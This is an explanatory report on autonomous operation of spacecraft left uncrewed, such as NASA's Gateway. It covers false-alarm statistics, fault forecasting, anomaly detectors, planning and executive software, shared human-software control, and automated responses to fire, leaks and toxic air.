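Suppose a pump fault occurs once in ten years on average, and a detector checks for it once a day. The chance *p* of the fault on any day is 0.1/365, or about 0.00027. If the detector catches a share *d* of real faults and gives a false alarm on a share *f* of the other days, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table compares two settings of the same detector, using invented rates.

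| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught | 99% | 90% |
| Fault-free days with a false alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 2.6% | 20% |
| False alarms in three years | 11 | 1.1 |
| Expected missed faults in three years | 0.003 | 0.03 |

With the sensitive setting, only about one alarm in 38 is real. Over a three-year mission, the strict setting avoids ten false alarms but adds 0.027 expected missed faults, so it is the better choice unless a missed fault is more than about 365 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a fault that could kill the crew may well be that bad. But a spacecraft would have thousands of such detectors. Even at the strict setting, 3,500 of them would raise three or four false alarms a day, and a crew of four would soon stop taking them seriously.

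Adding a second source of evidence helps far more than slightly changing the threshold. If an independent test with the same error rates as the sensitive detector also fails, the chance that the fault is real rises from 2.6% to 73%. This strongly supports diagnosing from patterns of tests, as TEAMS does, instead of reacting to each alarm. The gain largely disappears if both tests rely on the same sensor or power supply.

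The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the software does next. Badger and colleagues want detectors for damage to the ship's structure to produce few or no false positives, because each could set off an unnecessary and costly response. Running a spare fan for an hour on weak evidence does little harm, but the software should have more evidence before it shuts off half the cooling, provided the fault allows enough time to collect it.

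### Forecasting failures

Prognosis means forecasting a failure from a trend, before the equipment fails any test. It would be especially valuable on an empty ship, where software could start a spare before the old unit broke or warn the incoming crew to bring a part. In 2018, Badger and colleagues still listed prognosis among the functions an onboard vehicle manager would need. They also called for new algorithms to predict how structural damage would develop.

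Failures are hard to forecast partly because data is scarce. To learn how a pump behaves in its last months, engineers need records of similar pumps that ran until they failed, but a spacecraft has only a few pumps of each kind, and people try to replace them before they fail. A forecast also depends on how hard the equipment will work in the future.

Suppose a filter can tolerate a pressure drop of 16 kilopascals. The drop is now 10 and rising by 0.2 a month, so the filter should last another 30 months. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the filter could last between 20 and 60 months. On a three-year mission, the crew cannot tell from this estimate whether they will need a new filter.

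A trend may also have a harmless cause. One machine in Frank and Aaseng's tests, which uses microwaves to recover hydrogen from methane, can gradually clog with carbon. An increase in reflected microwave power may mean that the machine is failing, or only that it needs tuning. Some failures, such as a meteoroid strike, happen without warning.

Software prepared for flight since 2018 has included more diagnosis. *Autonomous Spacecraft Subsystem Fault Detection, Isolation, Diagnosis, and Recovery* (2022) describes components adapted for an experiment due to go to the ISS in February 2022. It is an account by Stottler Henke, an American software company, of its own product, and was written before the launch, so it cannot show how the components performed in orbit. Stottler Henke also reports that its software ran on a radiation-tolerant computer in a CubeSat, a very small satellite. Both projects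 concern finding and recovering from faults that have already happened. In 2025, Vera still listed onboard analysis of live telemetry for diagnosis as a technology gap for a Mars mission. Reliably forecasting faults would be harder still.

### Newer detectors and language models

Researchers studying learned detectors now have much better data. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares detectors on 84 months of telemetry from one European Space Agency mission and 21 months from another. Some learn from anomalies that people have labelled, and others look for unusual patterns without labels. According to the study, many spacecraft still depend on threshold alarms.

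Long recordings are a more realistic test than a few planted faults, but anomalies are rare in them, so some scores are misleading. If 1% of the data is anomalous, a program that labels everything "normal" is 99% accurate but detects no anomalies. The scores that matter are the share of real anomalies found and the share of alarms that are real. On a crewed spacecraft, the number of false alarms per day also matters.

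*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) tests a detector on the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal data and reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs unusual data poorly, so a large error serves as the warning. The 16 channels of telemetry came from four wheels on a real Earth-observation mission, but the researchers added artificial anomalies, including sudden spikes and steps, sometimes to all the channels and sometimes only to those of one wheel. The test shows whether a detector can find known shapes in real background noise, but a worn bearing may produce a fainter and less regular signal.

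Both studies used recorded telemetry, so they don't show whether the detectors would work in orbit. A detector also has to run on the spacecraft's own computer. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) addresses this requirement; "edge devices" are small computers close to the sensors. Even a better detector would leave the crew with the problem the ISS astronauts had in 2014, because a warning that something is unusual doesn't identify what has failed or what to do.

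Large language models might help diagnose faults. They can read drawings, hazard reports and records of earlier faults, which telemetry detectors don't use, and may suggest a cause that no engineer entered in a fault model. They could also help engineers build and update fault models, and this work would be easier to check because it could be done before launch.

To test how well models diagnose faults, researchers could replay past incidents, giving the model only the telemetry and documents that controllers had at the time. They would need to count confident wrong answers as well as correct ones, and run the model on hardware that could fly. The 2013 cooling failure would be a poor choice because several publications explain its cause, and a model might have been trained on them. It would be better to use unpublished incidents from the station's records, along with new faults planted by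 people who did not help build the system.

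## Planning, carrying out and coordinating the spacecraft's activities

Once a cooling pump failure has been diagnosed, someone has to choose which equipment to switch off, move the rest to another cooling loop and rearrange the day's work. On the ISS, people on the ground do this. For spacecraft that cannot rely on the ground, NASA divided the job among three kinds of software. A planner works out what should happen and when. An executive carries out the plan step by step and checks each result. A vehicle system manager connects these two with fault management and with the controllers that run each subsystem.

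### What a planner needs

A planner takes in four kinds of information:

- Goals are the things to get done, with some indication of which matter most.
- Resources include power, stored energy, cooling, computer memory and the crew's time.
- Rules limit how the activities can be arranged. One machine may have to finish before another starts, for example.
- The current state includes how full the batteries are, what is already running and what has failed.

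The planner produces a timetable that gives each activity a start and end time. It may have to leave out some of the less important goals. If no timetable satisfies all the rules, the planner should report that so a person or the vehicle system manager can decide which rule to relax.

Planning includes choosing the activities, while scheduling only sets times for activities already chosen. Frank describes a planner for a robot arm that handled test tubes in a mock-up of a station experiment. Each plan contained 50 to 70 actions of up to 28 types, and a long wait or a swapped pair of tubes could disrupt it. NASA's tests of software for running a whole spacecraft mostly involved scheduling, which is easier.

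### A schedule for one eclipse

Suppose a spacecraft spends 55 minutes in a planet's shadow, where its solar arrays produce no power. Its battery can safely supply 900 watt-hours (Wh) during that time, and the power system can deliver at most 1,200 watts at once. These numbers are invented.

| Equipment | Power | Running time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (computers and other electronics) | 400 W | 55 minutes | 367 Wh |
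| Fan | 200 W | 55 minutes | 183 Wh |
| Heater | 600 W | 30 minutes | 300 Wh |
| Recorder | 100 W | 25 minutes | 42 Wh |
| Total | | | 892 Wh |

The battery has enough energy, with 8 Wh to spare. But the avionics, fan and heater together already draw 1,200 watts, so the recorder can't run at the same time as the heater. The planner can run the heater for the first 30 minutes and the recorder for the last 25, or reverse the order.

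Now suppose that a fault at the start of the eclipse cuts the usable energy to 800 Wh. Dropping the recorder would not be enough, because the other three items need 850 Wh. The rules allow the fan to be off for at most 30 minutes. Switching it off for the full 30 minutes saves 100 Wh, which brings the total down to 792 Wh without cutting back the heater or recorder.

The planner could instead drop the recording, and the fan would then need to be off for only 15 minutes. Both timetables satisfy every rule, so people have to tell the planner in advance whether 25 minutes of data are worth an extra 15 minutes of still air.

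With the fan off, the avionics, heater and recorder draw only 1,100 watts, which is within the 1,200-watt limit, so the recorder and heater can now run together. A planner with a fixed rule that the recorder waits for the heater would still run them separately. It is better to give the planner the power limit and have it calculate which combinations are allowed.

The later the fault occurs, the fewer choices remain. Suppose the heater ran first and the fault occurs after 40 minutes. The spacecraft has already used 717 Wh, which leaves 83 Wh. The avionics alone need 100 Wh for the last 15 minutes, so no timetable can keep to the limit. The software would have to drain the battery further than usual or switch off some of the avionics.

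A person can solve this example on paper, but a computer needs the choices in mathematical form. One common form is a mixed-integer linear program, which combines quantities such as start times with yes-or-no choices. Suppose the heater starts at minute *h* and the recorder at minute *r*, and that they must not overlap. Let *x* be 1 if the heater goes first and 0 if the recorder does, and let *M* be a very large number. Two inequalities then express the rule:

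- *r* ≥ *h* + 30 − *M*(1 − *x*)
- *h* ≥ *r* + 25 − *Mx*

If *x* is 1, the first inequality makes the recorder wait until the heater has finished, and the second is true for any start times. If *x* is 0, the inequalities swap roles. Standard programs called solvers can handle many such choices together and discard large groups of timetables without checking each one.

### Turning a plan into commands

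The plan may contain only the line "run the heater for 30 minutes". To carry it out, the executive first checks that the recorder is off and then switches on the heater. A 600-watt heater on a 120-volt supply should draw 5 amps, so the executive checks that the current rises by about that much. After 30 minutes it switches the heater off and checks that the current has fallen, because if the heater's switch has stuck on, starting the recorder on time would push the power above its limit.

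When a check fails, the executive can resend the command, in case the first one got lost, or use an alternative that the plan provides, such as a second heater. It can also stop and wait for a person, or report the failure so that the planner can revise the timetable. The right choice depends on the command. Repeating "heater on" does no harm if the heater is already on, but repeating a command for a ten-second engine firing could fire the engine twice.

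The executive must also allow for activities that take longer than expected. If the recorder is set to start at minute 30 but the heater needs 33 minutes, the two will conflict. Setting the recorder to start when the heater finishes avoids this, but the recorder may then run out of time before the eclipse ends.

NASA has used two languages for writing such instructions. Timeliner, which runs on the ISS, groups instructions into "sequences" and sequences into larger "bundles". Frank explains that its constructs follow the decisions flight controllers make every day and read much like English, so people with little programming experience can write scripts. It also connects easily to the station's commands and telemetry.

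The other language, PLEXIL, was a joint project of NASA and Carnegie Mellon University and is now open-source. A PLEXIL plan attaches conditions to each step, such as what must be true before it starts and when it should end or repeat. A large step can contain smaller ones. PLEXIL tracks whether each step is waiting, running or finished, and other steps can use that information. Its executive can load a new plan while running, which makes it well suited to working with a planner.

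The PLEXIL executive always produces the same result when given the same plan and the same sequence of inputs, which helps engineers reproduce a failure on the ground. The plan itself can still contain a badly chosen step, and the executive will repeat that step whenever it runs the plan with the same inputs.

### One action on the space station

The best evidence for an executive on a real crewed spacecraft comes from the tests on the ISS experiment rack, which used Timeliner scripts. Frank reports that a single operator action started a script that issued 59 commands and monitored 236 data items, doing the work of three flight controllers. The script commanded both the rack and the station's core systems, including power and cooling, and included some fault detection and recovery. A web-based display let people follow its progress.

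These counts differ slightly from Stetson and colleagues' 57 commands and 276 checks, perhaps because a script can check one data item several times and the two extra commands belong to a later version.

Three controllers working for 40 minutes spend two person-hours on the job, so the script could save a useful amount of time. But flight controllers had chosen when to run it, even in the test that astronauts started, and had arranged for power and cooling to be available. The experiments were therefore a strong test of carrying out one well-understood procedure, but they did not test planning.

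A separate ISS experiment did include a small planner, for the water quality analyser that HyDE and IMS monitored in 2014 and 2015. It planned two to three weeks ahead, with up to six activities in each plan, chosen from 12 options under 10 constraints. The problem was simple enough that the team wrote its own planner instead of using a general one, which let them concentrate on making it work with the station's other software.

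### The simulated empty habitat

NASA also ran planning and executive software in the simulated empty habitat where it ran fault diagnosis on flight computers. In that test, which Aaseng and colleagues described in 2018, the software monitored 208 parameters for 159 faults and controlled 13 electrical loads (equipment that draws power). Six of the loads were real, three flight computers and three network switches, and the other seven were simulations or replayed recordings.

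Two programs shared control of the power. The power controller handled the batteries and switches, and the vehicle system manager decided how to use the electricity. Every five minutes they went through the same exchange:

1. The power controller forecast how much power and energy would be available over the next two hours.
2. The manager's planner made a schedule that showed when each load would be on or off, and ranked the loads in case some had to go off suddenly.
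3. The power controller applied the schedule. If a fault occurred in the power system, it switched off the lowest-ranked loads at once and sent the manager a new forecast.

This arrangement separates urgent decisions from slower ones. Because the power controller already had the ranking, it could protect the batteries without waiting for a new plan. This gave the manager time to find a better schedule.

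The planner had to make 312 on-or-off choices, one for each load in each of 24 five-minute periods. That allows about 10^94 schedules, too many to check individually. The planner used an open-source solver called SCIP.

In the hardest of the eight scenarios, a switch failed five minutes into a 55-minute eclipse and disconnected one of the two batteries. Each battery stored 3.78 kilowatt-hours (kWh), but under the rules the habitat could use only 30% of that, or 1.13 kWh. The table shows the energy needed for a full eclipse, with the loads ranked by importance.

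| Loads in use | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 2.21 kWh |
| Three least important switched off | 1.20 kWh |
| Experiment rack also off for 30 minutes | 1.10 kWh |
| Available from one battery | 1.13 kWh |

The planner had to keep the battery from falling below its limit during an eclipse. Switching off the two fans and the air monitor, the lowest-ranked loads, did not save quite enough power. The next load was an experiment rack with a freezer, whose specimens would spoil if it stayed off for more than 30 minutes. The planner switched the rack off for exactly 30 minutes, as early as possible, and the battery stayed within its limit. Simple load shedding, which works down a list of priorities, would have either run the battery too low or ruined the specimens.

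Another scenario involved a reactor in the habitat's life support that produced methane and a second machine that recovered hydrogen from it. There was nowhere to store the methane, so when the second machine failed, the manager also shut down the healthy reactor and kept both off in the new schedule.

Of the remaining scenarios, two had no faults, three involved lost computers or corrupted messages, and one reconnected the missing battery. All eight scenarios went as intended, but they covered only a few of the 159 faults. The team chose the power figures to produce interesting problems, and each load could only be on or off, whereas a real fan or heater may have several settings. The planner and executive ran on a desktop computer instead of a flight computer.

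A planner that looks only two hours ahead might also use energy on an experiment and leave too little for an engine firing in three hours. Aaseng and colleagues wanted future planners to look up to 24 hours ahead. Frank reports that the team later increased the number of loads to 24 and the number of operational constraints to about 50.

Much of the work went into getting the programs to communicate. Different teams had developed them over many years, and some of the computers stored the bytes of a number in a different order. Aaseng and colleagues found that each situation was fairly simple for any one program to handle, but that it was difficult to make all the programs behave correctly together in every situation.

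### Coordinating a whole spacecraft

Gateway would have had the same problem on a larger scale, because several countries were to supply its modules. NASA planned to arrange the control software in layers. Each subsystem, such as power or life support, would have its own controller. Each module would have a system manager above these controllers, and the vehicle system manager would coordinate the modules.

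In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Badger, Strawser and Claunch show how the layers would handle a tripped circuit that cuts power to an air monitor and some experiments.

1. The power controller detects the trip and reports it to the module's manager.
2. The life-support controller detects that the air monitor has stopped. It cannot tell whether the monitor has failed or lost power, so it also reports to the module's manager.
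3. With both reports, the module's manager can tell that the power fault explains the silent monitor. It instructs the life-support controller to wait while the power controller resets the circuit.
4. If the circuit trips again because an experiment is drawing too much current, the module's manager switches off that experiment before the next reset.
5. If the trouble comes from the solar arrays, which are on a different module, the problem goes up to the vehicle system manager.

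Without this coordination, the life-support controller might try to repair a healthy monitor while the power controller repeatedly switched the monitor's power on and off.

Under this design, controllers at the same level do not exchange data directly. The life-support controller only needs to record that its monitor depends on something external, while the manager above it holds the details of the connection. This keeps each controller simpler and lets engineers replace one without changing all the others. But the higher-level managers need an accurate model of how the subsystems depend on one another, and a connection missing from that model could lead to a wrong response.

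Anderson and Badger (2024), in *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, divide the vehicle system manager's work into four groups of functions.

| Group | Main work |
|---|---|
| Mission management and timeline execution | Prepare the timetable of activities and carry it out |
| Resource management | Share out power and other limited resources |
| Fault management | Monitor the spacecraft and coordinate responses that involve several modules |
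| Vehicle control and operation | Set the spacecraft's overall configuration and operating mode |

NASA planned to provide these capabilities in stages. The version at launch would have had full fault management, but only as much planning and resource management as it needed to keep the station safe. The final version was to run normal operations for up to 21 days without ground support, even if something failed.

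This order was sensible because controllers can prepare an ordinary timetable days in advance and send it up when they have contact, but faults can occur when they have none. The order also meant that Gateway would have needed controllers on the ground for much of its planning in its first years.

### Changing who is in control

NASA intended Gateway's vehicle system manager software to have more authority at some times than at others. According to Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026), it would have been fully autonomous when the station had no crew and no active ground control. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) says the software would only advise when a crew was aboard and the ground was fully monitoring the station. In between, people could control some functions while the software ran others.

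Badger, Strawser and Claunch describe a dial that sets how freely the software can issue commands. The software keeps analyzing and planning at every setting. For example, it might control the communications system by itself when the ship is empty, but hand control to the crew during a critical engine firing. When the crew gives control back, the software already has an up-to-date description of the spacecraft.

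Sharing control can still upset a plan. In the eclipse with only 800 Wh, the revised schedule has 8 Wh to spare. If an astronaut finds the air stuffy and turns the fan back on, it will use up that margin in two and a half minutes. The software should treat the astronaut's action as part of the current state and make a new plan, or warn that the recorder will have to stop. If it follows its old plan, it will switch the fan off again and work against the astronaut.

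Badger, Hollaway and Taylor (2020) argue in *When the Eyes Don't Have It* that long uncrewed periods require major changes to the usual relationship between people and automation. When contact with a spacecraft is limited, an operator cannot approve each action, so people have to set the software's limits and priorities beforehand.

On Gateway, people would also have given the manager most of its timetable. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues explain that people on the ground would create and check each "timeline" and send it to the station, where the manager would carry it out. A simple task in a timeline is one action at a set time. A compound task can wait for an event or choose between branches, so it can handle some uncertainty without a new plan. Gateway's vehicle autonomy would therefore mainly have carried out people's plans and repaired them when something went wrong.

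### A failed engine burn

Aaseng and colleagues worked through one such repair with their 2023 prototype for Gateway. The plan includes an engine firing, or burn, at a fixed time. The main engine can complete the burn in 4 minutes. If it fails, smaller engines can do it in 60, but they take time to warm up. The plan therefore starts heating them 90 minutes before ignition, even if nothing has gone wrong.

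The main engine has two separate control paths, either of which can fire it. Each path has a switch, which the software may be able to reset, and a controller card, which it cannot repair. If both cards fail before ignition, a coordinating program inside the vehicle system manager takes the following steps.

1. It receives a diagnosis that identifies a failed part.
2. It assumes at first that the fault is temporary. The planner looks up the recovery procedure for that fault and the executive carries it out.
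3. It waits to see whether the fault has cleared. After three unsuccessful attempts it records the fault as permanent.
4. It waits for the list of the fault's effects to settle. If only one path has failed, the engine has lost its backup path but still works, so the plan can stay as it is. With both paths gone, the main engine is unusable.
5. It checks which activities have already started and sends this information to the planner, along with the longer burn time.
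6. It receives a new timetable and passes it to the executive.

The wait in step 4 keeps the manager from unnecessarily replacing a 4-minute burn with a 60-minute one. If the switches on both paths have opened temporarily, the software that works out the effects will at first report that the main engine is lost, although a reset might restore it within moments.

The longer burn affects activities many hours later. Both the burn and some of the later experiments must happen during what Aaseng and colleagues call a "thermal excursion", presumably a period when the spacecraft is outside its usual thermal conditions. Each excursion can last at most two hours, and they must be at least ten hours apart. The times below, in minutes after ignition, follow from these rules.

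| Activity | Main engine | Backup engines |
|---|---|---|
| Burn | 0 to 4 | 0 to 60 |
| Tracking after the burn | 34 to 64 | 90 to 120 |
| Earliest start of next thermal excursion | 604 | 660 |
| Large ground antenna available | 570 to 690 | 570 to 690 |

One of the experiments takes 30 minutes and should preferably happen while the large antenna is available. A main-engine burn leaves plenty of time for this, but after a backup burn, exactly 30 minutes remain between the earliest start of the excursion and the end of the antenna's availability. Users also prefer this experiment to come before another one. Aaseng and colleagues treat the delay as forcing a choice between the two preferences. In their example, they had ranked the order of the experiments higher, so the planner moved the first experiment outside the antenna's window and cancelled the transmission of its data.

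The planner also has to account for what the spacecraft has already done. The original plan switches off the main engine's heaters 20 minutes before ignition. If the software discovers the failure before then, it can remove this step. If the heaters are already off, the planner has to keep the step and extend it to fit the longer burn.

The prototype produced the correct plan in all seven scenarios. This is good evidence that the programs can work together on a problem whose consequences extend over half a day. But diagnosis was easy in these scenarios, because every fault had a single identifiable cause and no test result was "unknown". The backup engines never failed, and the planner repaired an existing plan instead of making one from scratch.

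When the diagnosis is less certain, writing a separate recovery for every possible group of suspect parts would be impractical. Aaseng and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to which functions the spacecraft has lost. If the main engine cannot fire, the backup burn is the right response whichever part has failed. They also suggest that a more cautious manager could switch to the backup engines as soon as the main engine was one fault away from being lost. That would reduce the danger of a failure during the burn but cause the delays shown in the table.

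Few earlier projects combined planning, execution and fault management in this way. The main exception was Remote Agent, which included Livingstone and ran on the Deep Space 1 probe. A planner on the Earth Observing One satellite chose scientific observations but did not handle faults. Software for the small ASTERIA satellite responded to a fault by stopping and clearing the current plan. This is reasonable for a probe that can wait safely for instructions, but a crewed spacecraft may need to complete an engine burn on time.

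### Responding to lost contact without new flight software

Gateway's engineers wanted to add a complex response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth, but by then the project's schedule limited how much they could change the flight software, so they implemented it with data instead. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Management* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vehicle systems manager's existing planner could build the response out of simpler behaviours.

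The manager kept much of its information in databases, outside the program code. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues write that these databases included task definitions, constraints and starting conditions. Engineers could therefore give the planner new tasks and rules without changing the planner itself.

Suppose the flight software can already point the antenna at Earth, switch to a spare radio, turn off an experiment and wait for a signal. New data can define restored contact as the goal, require the antenna to be pointed before the radio transmits, and set how long to wait after each attempt. The planner can then arrange the existing actions into a response. If power is short, it can turn off the experiment first, and if the spare radio has already failed, it can skip that step. A fixed script would need a separate branch for each situation.

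Loss of contact is a particularly useful case to handle this way, because the response must already be aboard when the link fails and controllers can no longer send up a missing procedure. The response must also distinguish an unexpected loss of contact from a planned one, since NASA intended to leave the empty station out of contact most of the time.

The planner can use only the actions that the flight software provides, and adding another would still require new code. Incorrect data can also be as dangerous as incorrect code. For example, a wrong waiting time could make the spacecraft switch radios just as a signal was about to arrive. So engineers still have to test the complete response, even if the code has not changed.

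### What NASA tested and what is left

The programme for a flight software workshop in Maryland from 23 to 26 March 2026 included Ohi and colleagues' presentation. NASA announced that it was pausing Gateway on the workshop's second day, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026).

By then, NASA reports, the research team behind the simulated habitat had passed its technology to the group designing Gateway's manager, for use in the flight software. Engineers in Houston had also tested autonomy software on a stand-in for the station in September 2019. According to Aerospace America, the test included choosing which data to send to the ground first, based on the spacecraft's activities and condition. This matters when the link is too slow to send everything.

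Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, describe a later test environment, "Gateway in a Box", which simulated the station, its subsystems and visiting spacecraft. During development, the team could test the vehicle system manager only with simplified versions of the module managers. Tests with the complete versions were planned for the end, and Dabney and colleagues warned that unexpected behaviour could still appear when the real programs interacted. NASA almost certainly decided to stop before those tests, so the most important question about the layered design, whether the complete managers work together as intended, remains open. Badger (2026), in *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, still describes autonomous control of complex, safety-critical spacecraft as a significant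 technology gap.

Some of the software can still be used without Gateway. Gateway's programs ran on the core Flight System, a NASA framework through which separate programs exchange messages and use common services. Swartwout (2025), in *JSC's Experience with core Flight System (cFS)*, reports that more than 40 NASA missions have used the framework and that engineers in Houston are also using it for Orion. The framework can run the same code on a developer's desktop, in a laboratory and on a spacecraft. Other projects can also use PLEXIL and the SCIP solver.

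The parts that describe Gateway itself will be harder to reuse. A new spacecraft needs its own fault models, task definitions and rules about which equipment can run together. A planner written for Gateway could schedule a lunar base's heaters, but only after engineers had worked out how much power the heaters use and how long they can stay off.

Northrop Grumman is preparing three lunar demonstrations, which are the clearest case of reuse so far. Spaceflight Now lists autonomy among the technologies the demonstrations will take from the HALO module. Northrop Grumman was building that one module, while NASA's team in Houston was developing the manager for the whole station, so the demonstrations may reuse more of the software for running a single module than of the software for coordinating several.

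## Repairs, leaks and fires when there is no one to act

Many repairs need a person even when the plan is good. At Salyut 7 in 1985, even a perfect diagnosis would not have replaced the dead batteries. Software can close a motorized valve, but a person has to turn one that has only a handle. Astronauts on the ISS also look behind panels, take water samples, swap failed boxes and carry the fire extinguishers.

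Designers of a spacecraft that will sometimes be empty can try to eliminate the need for a job the crew would normally do, install a machine to do it, or leave it for the returning crew. Badger and colleagues considered these options for fire, toxic air and loss of pressure. They want to extend the time before these emergencies become critical from seconds to hours.

### Fire

When a fire alarm goes off on the ISS, software can shut off the airflow. The astronauts check whether there is smoke, measure the air in different places to find the source, and close hatches by hand. They fight the fire with portable extinguishers. NASA relies mainly on preventing fires, using materials and designs that are unlikely to catch fire.

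With nobody aboard, software can cut power to the equipment most likely to be burning. That may be enough if an electrical fault is feeding the fire, but not if the flames have spread. Badger and colleagues warn that designers' assumptions about which machines will be off usually no longer hold by the time the spacecraft flies. The ship could then have no fire protection around a machine that has to keep running. Smoke detectors need moving air, and the motors of the fans that move it can start a fire.

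Fixed extinguishers would not need a crew, but Williams-Byrd and colleagues write that they were too heavy for earlier spacecraft. They suggest a robot that carries a portable extinguisher filled with gas instead of water. The robot would need time to reach the fire, and a closed hatch could block the robot's way. Badger and colleagues would put fixed extinguishers only where the risk is greatest, which would save some of the mass.

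Lowering the share of oxygen in the cabin would protect everything in it from fire, but turning off the oxygen supply does this only slowly. If the cabin loses 0.1% of its air a day and the ship replaces it with pure nitrogen, oxygen takes about 336 days to fall from 21% of the air to 15% (21 × e^(−0.001 × 336) ≈ 15). To reach 15% soon after the crew left, the ship would have to vent 29% of its air and replace it with nitrogen. It would need to carry that nitrogen, as well as enough oxygen to reverse the change later.

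Williams-Byrd and colleagues leave open whether the ship should restore normal air days, weeks or months before the crew arrives. Restoring it early leaves more time to check the air, but it also removes the protection against fire just as machines that have been idle for months start up again.

### Toxic air

Station crews train mainly for one kind of toxic-air emergency, an ammonia leak from the external cooling loops into the cabin. Sensors in the cooling system can detect such a leak, but crews have to notice a spill inside the cabin on their own. They first protect themselves, then isolate the source and repair the damage if possible.

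When the cabin is empty, the software still has to isolate a leaking line, but it needs to clean the air promptly only if the leaked substance damages equipment. Otherwise the cleaning can wait until shortly before the crew returns, and the arriving astronauts can replace the used filters. A ship that cleans its air immediately needs enough filter capacity to clean it again if the leak recurs.

Venting the contaminated air into space would save the filters, but the escaping gas would push the ship, and the electronics would have to keep working at low pressure. The ship would also need spare gas to refill the cabin. Badger and colleagues would prefer a cooling system that cannot release poison into the cabin. Even with such a system, overheated plastics can still give off toxic vapours, and discharging a carbon dioxide extinguisher makes the air unbreathable.

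### Loss of pressure

On the station, pressure sensors or the astronauts detect a leak. Badger and colleagues put the crew's limit at 10.2 pounds per square inch (psi), the pressure at which lack of oxygen becomes a danger. The crew should have at least 15 minutes to reach an escape craft before the pressure falls that low. The sensors can show that air is escaping, but a person is usually needed to find exactly where.

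Astronauts also have to close the hatches, but an empty ship can keep them shut from the start, as NASA planned for the ISS in 2011. If air at 20°C leaks from a volume *V* (in cubic metres) through a hole of area *A* (in square metres), the pressure falls from *P*₀ to *P*₁ in about *V*/(199*A*) × ln(*P*₀/*P*₁) seconds.

Suppose a ship has four modules of 100 cubic metres each, and a meteoroid makes a hole 1 centimetre wide in one of them. With the hatches open, the pressure falls from 14.7 to 10.2 psi in about 2.6 hours. With the hatches shut, the punctured module reaches 10.2 psi in 39 minutes, but the other three lose no air. Shutting the hatches saves most of the air but gives the equipment near the hole less time. To meet the target of hours, that equipment must work in a near vacuum, or the ship must manage without it.

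The escaping air also acts like a weak thruster, and the ship must correct for it to keep its antennas and solar arrays pointed. Software can make this correction, but it can't patch the hull. Badger and colleagues suggest that NASA invest in self-sealing materials and in robots that can make the repair.

Otherwise the returning astronauts would have to do it in spacesuits. They might have to work in a vacuum, because refilling the module first would waste air through the hole. Whether they could get in would depend on where the airlock was and whether a person in a spacesuit could fit through the hatches.

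### Robots or built-in equipment

Badger and colleagues recommend that NASA settle three design choices early, because each affects the rest of the ship:

- fixed sensors throughout the ship, or a robot that carries sensors to where they are needed
- motors on the valves and switches, or a robot hand that can operate them
- a backup installed beside each important unit, or shared spares that a robot can fit

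Fixed sensors can monitor a module continuously, but each needs a way to send its data, and many need wiring and power. A few can measure a module's air temperature, while locating a leak to within centimetres could take a great many. A robot could carry a better instrument, such as a thermal camera, from place to place. But it can be in only one place at a time, has to recharge, and cannot pass through a shut hatch. The two work well together if a few fixed sensors raise the alarm and a robot then inspects the area.

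Motors can operate valves much faster than a robot that first has to reach them. But they add mass and wiring, and a motor can jam or move a valve by mistake. The oil and gas industry has studied the same choice for offshore platforms, and Badger and colleagues report that robots initially appeared cheaper than putting a motor on every valve. However, mass matters much more on a spacecraft than on a platform.

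Suppose a ship has 60 valves. Twelve of them must close within minutes, so they need motors in any design. Each motor weighs 1.5 kilograms with its wiring and has a 1% chance of failing while the ship is empty. A robot weighs 70 kilograms with its dock and spare parts and has a 10% chance of failing. These numbers are invented, and the failures are assumed to be independent.

| Design | Added mass | Average number of valves that nothing can turn |
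|---|---|---|
| Motors on all 60 valves | 90 kg | 0.6 |
| 12 motors and one robot | 88 kg | 4.9 |
| 12 motors and two robots | 158 kg | 0.6 |

One robot saves almost no mass, and if it fails, 48 valves cannot be operated. A second robot makes the system as reliable as the motors but adds 68 kilograms. For valves alone, the motors are the better choice. Two robots would be worth their mass only if they also replaced at least 68 kilograms of other equipment, such as fixed sensors and installed backups. Badger and colleagues therefore recommend considering the three choices together, since one robot might do several of the jobs.

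The result depends heavily on the robot's reliability. If its chance of failing were 2% instead of 10%, the design with one robot would lose about 1.1 valves on average.

An installed backup can take over from a failed pump immediately, but it protects only that pump. One shared spare can replace any of several identical pumps, so the ship can carry fewer spares. To fit it, a robot has to reach the failed pump, close off the fluid, undo the connectors and test the new unit. Any of these steps can go wrong, so shared spares suit equipment that the ship can do without for a while. Cooling and attitude control need installed backups that can run at least until a robot has made the repair.

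### What robots have done inside stations

In a 2018 study, Badger and colleagues reported that people commanded or supervised every action of the ISS's external robot arms, usually with only minutes between commands. They wanted robots on an empty ship to work for days between commands. That is a large change because written procedures rely on the astronaut's common sense. An astronaut can follow the instruction "vacuum the filter", but a robot also needs instructions for how to hold the hose, what path to follow and how hard to press.

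NASA's Robonaut 2 has arms and hands that can use some human tools, and legs for climbing along handrails. In ground tests in Houston in 2019, remote operators had it plan and take steps along handrails, and find and handle objects, according to Aerospace America. The first test dealt with delays and gaps in the link to the robot, and a later one dealt with unknown obstacles and clutter. Both tests were preparation for work on the ISS.

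Robonaut was not on the station when NASA began planning its main caretaking tests, which Smith (2020) describes in *Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking (ISAAC)*. For this project, NASA demonstrated cargo handling with Robonaut only in a software simulation. The tests in orbit used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot of about 10 kilograms that flies on jets of air from its fans.

The first of these tests, in April 2021, simulated a build-up of carbon dioxide on the station. NASA reports that an Astrobee called Bumble found a sock blocking an air vent and signalled for help to clear it. Bumble then mapped part of the Japanese module, where it bumped into stray cables and had to untangle itself. It finished the map with some help from operators on the ground. Smith's plan also put most of the caretaking software on the ground.

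The robot therefore did the inspection but not the repair. On an empty spacecraft, nobody could have removed the sock, and software on the ground could not have directed the search during a long gap in contact.

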